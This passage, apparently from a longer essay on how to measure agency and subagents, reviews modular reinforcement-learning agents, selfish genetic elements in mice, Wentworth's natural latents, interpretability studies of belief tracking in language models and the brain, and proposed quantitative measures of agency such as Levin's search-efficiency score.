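In a simulation, researchers can build subagents and test whether they help. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal with four needs, such as food and water. Its store of each resource ran down steadily, and it had to move around a grid to keep all four near a target of 5. One version of the animal had a single learner, and the other had four, each rewarded for only one need. All four learners received the full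 input and scored each possible move, and the animal used the summed scores to choose its move. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single learner needed a long initial period of random exploration to do well. The four learners did as well or better with almost none, probably because each need drew the animal to places the other learners would not have chosen.

Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed the fourth store at 20. The four learners kept the other stores near their targets, while the single learner did not. But the reward formula probably explains part of this. The single learner's reward was the reduction in

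D = √[(5 − h₁)⁴ + (5 − h₂)⁴ + (5 − h₃)⁴ + (5 − h₄)⁴]

where h₁ to h₄ are the stores. If only the first store is off target, raising it from 4 to 5 earns a reward of 1. With the fourth store stuck at 20, the same improvement earns √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002. The separate learner for that need still earns 1. A fairer opponent would be a single learner whose reward was the sum of the four separate rewards.

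The group's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found advantages in a wider range of environments, and these advantages persisted as the number of needs increased. It suggests that this may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

These learners come close to meeting all three conditions, but they do so because someone built them that way. Each has its own reward and learned estimates, and would adapt if its preferred moves stopped working. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* reports that a model with a separate module for each goal fits human navigation better than the alternatives tested. As with committees, a good fit to behaviour does not show that the brain has such modules.

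### Genes with interests of their own

The best quantitative evidence comes from selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. House mice carry one called the *t* haplotype, a large block of genes inherited together. A male with one copy passes it to 90% of his offspring instead of the usual 50%. Embryos with two copies usually die.

These two facts are enough for a prediction. If females pass on *t* at the normal rate and nothing else matters, the proportion of adults that carry it should settle at

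y = 1 − √(1/m − 1)

where m is the male transmission rate. For m = 0.9, two thirds of adult mice should be carriers. The real figure is much lower, and biologists call this the *t* paradox. In a wild population in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, only about 1% of matings would be between two carriers, which implies that about one mouse in ten carried *t*. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, reported a decline over 5.5 years that the two facts could not explain.

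The missing factor was competition between sperm. According to Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022), in *Selfish migrants*, a carrier sires only 11% to 19% of a litter if the female also mates with a normal male. Take 15%. In a litter the carrier sires alone, *t* reaches 90% of the young, compared with 50% for an ordinary gene copy. In a shared litter, it reaches 0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5%, compared with 25%. If a proportion f of females mate with two males and the rest with one, a rare *t* should spread only if

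(1 − f) × 0.9 + 2f × 0.135 > 0.5

The factor of 2 comes from each shared litter involving two males. If carriers are otherwise as healthy as other mice, *t* should therefore spread when fewer than about 63% of females mate twice and die out when more do.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour. Females mate with more males in crowded places, and a carrier that stays at home is more likely to mate with another carrier, so *t* should gain by making mice leave, especially when the population is dense. Runge and colleagues simulated 49 patches of habitat, and *t* consistently evolved to make its carriers leave more often, even though 30% of migrants died on the way. Biologists had already seen this in wild mice, and *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* also reports it in controlled tests. The model therefore explained a known behaviour and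 identified its causes as the losses in shared litters and the harm from having two copies.

Another prediction has less support. Female carriers lose about 40% of their litter if they mate only with a male carrier, so selection should favour females that mate with several males. The study of the wild population found no sign of this in 682 litters, though matings between carriers may have been too rare for it to show.

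### Why mice still look like single agents

If genomes contain such conflicts, it is puzzling that biologists can predict so much by treating an animal as one agent. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, offer an answer. Consider a gene that distorts some trait of the animal, which gets it into a fraction (1 + t)/2 of a carrier's offspring but reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c. It spreads from rarity if

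t(1 − c) > c

A gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the distortion but reduces fitness by s spreads if s < c. Suppose s is 0.15. A distorter with t = 0.35 and c = 0.23 spreads at first, because 0.35 × 0.77 = 0.27, which is greater than c, but then a suppressor spreads and eliminates it. A weaker distorter with t = 0.17 and c = 0.08 also spreads, but a suppressor doesn't, because s is greater than c. Suppression therefore removes large distortions but leaves small ones. Selection also tends to make distorters stronger, which makes suppression more likely.

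This depends on suppressors arising readily by mutation. Scott and West relaxed that assumption in simulations of whole genomes, and the majority of genes still generally prevailed. Their argument covers only genes that gain by changing a trait. A gene that simply kills rival sperm can persist without making the animal behave any less like a single agent.

### Why the idea works better for genes

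A biologist can work out what would benefit *t* from how it is inherited, without first observing what it does. In a brain or a language model, researchers usually infer a part's goal from the behaviour they want to explain, so almost any behaviour will fit some goal. Inheritance also determines which genes belong to the same subagent. Genes that are always inherited together share an interest, and, as *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* explains, conflict typically arises between elements that are inherited differently. For example, plants usually inherit mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, only through the seed, so mitochondrial genes gain nothing from pollen. In many species some of these genes disable pollen, and genes in the nucleus restore it. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* argues that the theory is now good enough to guide searches of genomes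 for unidentified elements.

Genes meet the condition about information least well. A copy of *t* inside a mouse senses nothing, and in Runge and colleagues' model it responds to crowding only through the mouse's senses. It also cannot adapt during the mouse's life. The lineage of *t* copies adapts over many generations, much as a population of *E. coli* can lose an outdated link between lactose and maltose when no single cell can. The subagent is therefore the lineage, and the DNA in one mouse is more like one of its tools.

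Most trained networks have nothing like separate inheritance. Training adjusts every weight to reduce a single measure of error, so no part gains when the whole does worse. Exceptions include the two opposed networks in a generative adversarial network, and an actor and critic that learn from different signals. Researchers can work out what each part of these systems should do before looking inside, so these systems are better test cases for methods of finding subagents than a chatbot with many personas.

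## Measuring how systems represent agency

Most of the tests so far start from a researcher's chosen definition of "agent", and these definitions give conflicting answers even for two thermostats. Researchers could instead study the concepts that trained systems form. Brains and neural networks both have to predict how people, animals and machines behave. If very different systems all learn to separate agents from other things in the same way, researchers could study that distinction instead of inventing their own.

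Wentworth came to this idea partly through a failed experiment. *The Plan* (2023) describes how he took published equations for chemotaxis in *E. coli* and looked for a naive Bayes model embedded in them. The search was practical because the equations he had to solve were linear, but the problem was so underdetermined that the solution was extremely unstable numerically. He concluded that his definition lacked constraints that people rely on when they see something as an agent. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to real things around it, which requires a definition of what counts as a thing. That definition has to cover the agent too, since there is no boundary in the laws of physics between a bacterium and the water. Wentworth said in his AXRP interview that an agent is itself an abstraction.

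### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth calls an abstraction natural if a wide variety of minds in the same environment would come to use it. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly update, describes two ways to look for such abstractions.

One approach starts from physical systems. In a box of gas, every collision magnifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving. After a short time, the only information that still helps to predict the gas is its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This holds for any observer who starts with some uncertainty, however intelligent. The other approach starts from minds. Researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of the real world, look for internal structures that recur, and work out what those structures represent. The 2023 plan describes a hypothetical instrument based on this second approach, a "pragmascope", which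 would measure what counts as a thing in a given environment.

The most developed part of the theory is the natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂.
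- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas. You can estimate it from either chunk alone, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in the other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's. Her latent can be worked out from either part alone, and Bob's must contain any such information because it explains everything the two parts share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice has a guarantee only if hers can be worked out from each of them alone.

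A goal could be a natural latent. For example, a rat might want either food or water all day, and each of two runs through a maze might reveal which. If the runs have nothing else in common, what the rat wants is a natural latent over them. But the bias of a loaded die is also a natural latent over two long batches of rolls. The conditions for a natural latent can therefore show that two observers share a variable, but not that the variable is a goal.

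According to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, the guarantee can also fail when two agents' predictions differ very slightly, because their natural latents may not match. Real agents never agree exactly. A later addition to the essay offers a partial fix. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests finding natural latents in data by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The original proof of the theorem in its title was faulty. A computer-checked replacement followed in August 2026, but it allowed the errors to grow by a factor of 1,771. Others soon lowered this factor to 96, which is still too large for most real data.

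Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents indicate which variables a high-level description should contain, but not the laws that connect them or the format in which a mind should store them. He also doesn't know how to generate a realistic set of molecules from a high-level summary. The approach through minds is much less developed, because nobody has a general account of how structure in the environment ends up in a network.

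One reader of the update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI might have no use for them. The reader also compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This worry seems fair for agency, which is far less well understood than a gas.

### Other people's beliefs in language models

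Researchers have begun to measure how language models represent agents, mostly with the false-belief task. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands Sally's belief will predict that she looks in the basket.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in 2024 Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on two small models and could read both the true state of a story and what a character in it believed. Bortoletto and colleagues found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions represent beliefs better. However, irrelevant changes in wording altered the representation of the character's belief, while that of the true state was fairly stable.

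In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how Meta's Llama-3-70B tracks characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second and stores the labels together. To answer a question, it uses the character's and container's labels to find the right drink's label, then looks up the drink.

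To test this, they copied activations from one story into another. Suppose the correct answer is tea, the first drink, in the source story and coffee, the second drink, in the receiving story. Copying activations from a late layer made the model answer "tea", as expected if those activations encoded the answer itself. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the receiving story. Beer was not the correct answer in either story, so the copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink". The experiment used only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly.

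This is good evidence that the model uses a record of who knows what, but it is less clear that the record is about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared beliefs with photographs and copied data, which can also go out of date. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the truck moves after she leaves. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the computer code, a program copies a list and then changes the original.

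In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, much the same attention heads, the units that carry out attention, responded in all three cases. A separate set of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin and colleagues then took the average difference between outdated and up-to-date cases in each domain and added it to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions. The table compares how far this shifted the answers with the effect of the difference from the questions' own domain:

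| Questions about | Difference taken from beliefs | From photographs | From code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal from stories about photographs changed answers about Alice's beliefs slightly more than a signal from belief stories did. These heads seem to represent "this record is out of date" rather than "this person is mistaken". Sahin and colleagues point out that other circuits might be specific to beliefs, and that their stories were simple. They also did not test how models represent intentions or desires. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether language models have concepts of self and other, but its experiments concern the link between attributing mental states and understanding what speakers mean. There is therefore less evidence about goals than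 about beliefs.

### Other people's beliefs in the brain

The human brain may have more specialised machinery for representing what others think. Sahin and colleagues review brain scans in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs or maps. Patterns of activity there also carry information about what another person believes, whether or not the belief is true. Some researchers suspect that the stronger response instead reflects the different demands that stories about beliefs place on working memory.

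There is also causal evidence from a 2010 study, in which Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region while people judged moral stories. In some stories, a woman gives a friend a harmless substance that she thinks is poison. With the region disrupted, people judged such failed attempts less harshly, as though the woman's belief mattered less. This shows that the region contributes to taking other people's beliefs into account, though nobody has changed the content of a belief represented in the brain as precisely as Prakash and colleagues did in a language model.

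Antonia Hamilton and Scott Grafton found in 2006 that a part of the parietal cortex responded less when people saw a hand reach for the same object again, even if the hand took a different path. This suggests that the area represents the goal of the reach and not just the hand's movement.

People also see agents where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and almost all of them described characters who chased, fought and hid. An instrument that detected when a person's brain represents something as an agent would therefore give a positive reading for the triangles.

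### Whether different networks converge

Wentworth's approach, which goes through minds, depends on different systems forming similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) as a sign that they do. Huh's team checked whether pictures close together in a vision network had captions close together in a language model. The overlap was larger for better language models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the team left open whether this means weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

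Networks can produce the same output without having the same internal structure. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produced the same picture but had different histories. One had evolved over many generations as people picked images they liked, and changing a single one of its weights could open the mouth of a skull in the picture. The other had been trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished image, and similar changes just distorted it. However, training on a single picture does very little to favour well-organised networks.

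In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks for purely statistical reasons. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what score chance would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

That remaining agreement may be enough for some shared concepts, since a concept such as "dog" mainly depends on the right things being close together. None of these studies tested agency. A direct test would be to train networks of different designs on videos of rocks, thermostats and animals, then check whether they grouped the same things together. If a network represents something as an agent, it should also predict that the thing will find a new way to its goal when the old one is blocked.

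### Agency as a question of which tools work

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues propose determining a system's degree of agency by interacting with it. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) treats cognitive terms as "interaction protocols", so saying that a system has goals means predicting that certain tools will work on it. One can rewire a system, reset its target, train it with rewards or give it reasons. Experiments can determine which of these predicts and controls it best, and any system can be tested, including ones that aren't alive.

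Chis-Ciure and Levin's favourite example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* describes experiments that used a drug to change the pattern of voltages across the worm's body. The worm still had one head and looked normal, but when researchers cut it, the middle piece grew two heads. It did so again after later cuts, with no change to its genes. The voltage pattern therefore stores what the worm will build if injured. It is a decouplable state, meaning that it can differ from the worm's present shape, and it controls behaviour. Resetting it is much easier than redesigning the worm gene by gene.

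A thermostat also has a target that anyone can reset. Levin's group would accept this and put the thermostat low on the scale. But success in changing a system's behavior depends on the experimenter as well as the system. Someone who fails to train a worm may have chosen a bad reward, and a new drug could make rewiring easier than training without any change in the worm.

### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number that depends less on the experimenter's skill. They compare the cost of reaching a goal by random search with the cost to the organism:

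K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

If K is 0, the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means that it is ten times as efficient.

Their first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal 100 micrometres (about ten cell lengths) away. They estimate the time for a random walk as L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how fast a randomly moving cell spreads out. D is 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives a time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the real cell takes about 100 seconds. The ratio is 150 to 200, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

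They acknowledge that another standard formula, L²/2D, would lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The figure of 100 seconds is more doubtful, because they also say that the cell extends by about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. At that rate it would need 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5.

A more basic problem is that K can be high for things with no agency. A silica bead one micrometre wide would take about 23,000 seconds to drift 100 micrometres through water by random motion, but it sinks that far in about 180 seconds. If the goal is the bottom of the dish, the bead's K is 2.1, about the same as the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the random searcher to face the same constraints as the organism, so they could count gravity as a constraint and give the bead a K of 0. But someone would then have to decide, without help from K, which parts of the amoeba's chemistry are constraints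 and which are its strategy.

The choice of baseline matters even more in their second example. Barium destroys a planarian's head, and within 37 days the worm grows a new one that tolerates barium. About 2,700 genes change their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to find one particular combination of ten of these genes, which would take a random search about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. This makes K about 21. If a million combinations would have worked, K would be about 15. Nobody knows how many would work, so the value of K mostly reflects the number assumed. They reply that using K requires researchers to state such assumptions openly, which is true and useful.

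Chis-Ciure and Levin also respond to critics of the wider programme. Fred Adams argues that real cognition requires representations that can be false and that present things under a particular aspect. Carrie Figdor objects to assigning cognitive functions to organisms without considering their evolutionary history. Loy and colleagues found that evidence of associative learning in single cells was limited and often hard to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin offer the worm's voltage pattern as an answer to Adams, but concede that K does not by itself amount to cognition in his sense. The voltage pattern is much better evidence than K, because researchers changed it and predicted what would grow.

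### What thermometers needed

The 2023 plan suggests that sciences often advance quickly once people can measure their subject properly. Temperature is an encouraging precedent because people built thermometers long before they knew what temperature was, a history the philosopher Hasok Chang told in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by touch. They trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with touch, and later used them to correct it. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives one reading. Thermometer makers also needed fixed points. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but they found that its temperature varied with the vessel and the air pressure, and that the steam above it was steadier.

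Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms still involved a circular problem, because it required an accurate thermometer. In the 1840s Victor Regnault avoided this by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities gave similar ones. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, because each stage used an imperfect standard to build a better one.

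A measure of agency can start from a ranking that almost everyone would accept, with a human above a bacterium and a bacterium above a rock. There are no accepted fixed points to calibrate it against, but researchers could make some by building systems whose parts they know, such as the simulated animal with four learners, one for each need. If a method cannot find those four learners, there is little reason to trust it to find subagents in a brain.

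Current instruments would mostly fail Regnault's test. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders, the tool that found the "toxic persona" feature, several times on the same layer of a language model. They changed only the random starting point, but just about 30% of the features were the same. Different types of instrument also disagree, as the two thermostats showed.

The biggest difference between temperature and agency may be that temperature turned out to be a single quantity. If two objects each exchange no heat with a third, they exchange none with each other, so one number is enough to rank them. Nothing comparable is known for agency. The fly's compass guides its behaviour very accurately but concerns only direction, while a large language model has a vast amount of information but may have no stable goal, and there is no obvious way to rank the two. Researchers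 could still make progress by splitting the concept. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, which distinguished heat from temperature. Similarly, "agency" may turn out to cover several quantities that usually occur together in animals.

Theory has to develop along with the instruments. Wentworth compares the situation to that of Newton, who had to work out force, mass and acceleration together and could tell he had the right concepts because a simple law connected them. Nobody has found such a law for goals, beliefs and optimisation.

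### What measurement might leave out

A critic can argue that even a perfect measurement of how systems represent agency would not show which things are agents. Every brain and network could represent the triangles in a film as agents, and the triangles would still not be agents. To find the internal variable that represents "agent", researchers also need examples that they already consider agents, so mistakes in those examples could carry over into the measurement. And once we know everything a bacterium does, whether to call it an agent seems to be a decision about how to use the word.

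Wentworth's best reply is an example from information theory. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secret data by radio, and they ensure that its signal has zero correlation with the data. An eavesdropper might still recover the data from more complicated statistical patterns. If the signal has zero mutual information with the data, no analysis of the signal can recover anything. Mutual information is therefore a better definition of a leak than correlation, not just a different one, because it provides the guarantee the engineers wanted.

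The history of temperature supports this reply. Metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat from the skin faster. That rate, which physicists can also measure, is part of what someone might once have called the real coldness that thermometers miss.

The reply works when people can say what they want the concept of agency for. Someone who wants to know whether a system will find a way around an obstacle can test a definition by how well it predicts that. The triangles do not meet such a definition because they only repeat the movements in the film. Someone who wants to know whether it is wrong to harm the system needs a different definition, and better predictions of its behaviour may not be enough to choose one. Researchers can then measure whether a system meets each definition, but people still have to choose the purpose.
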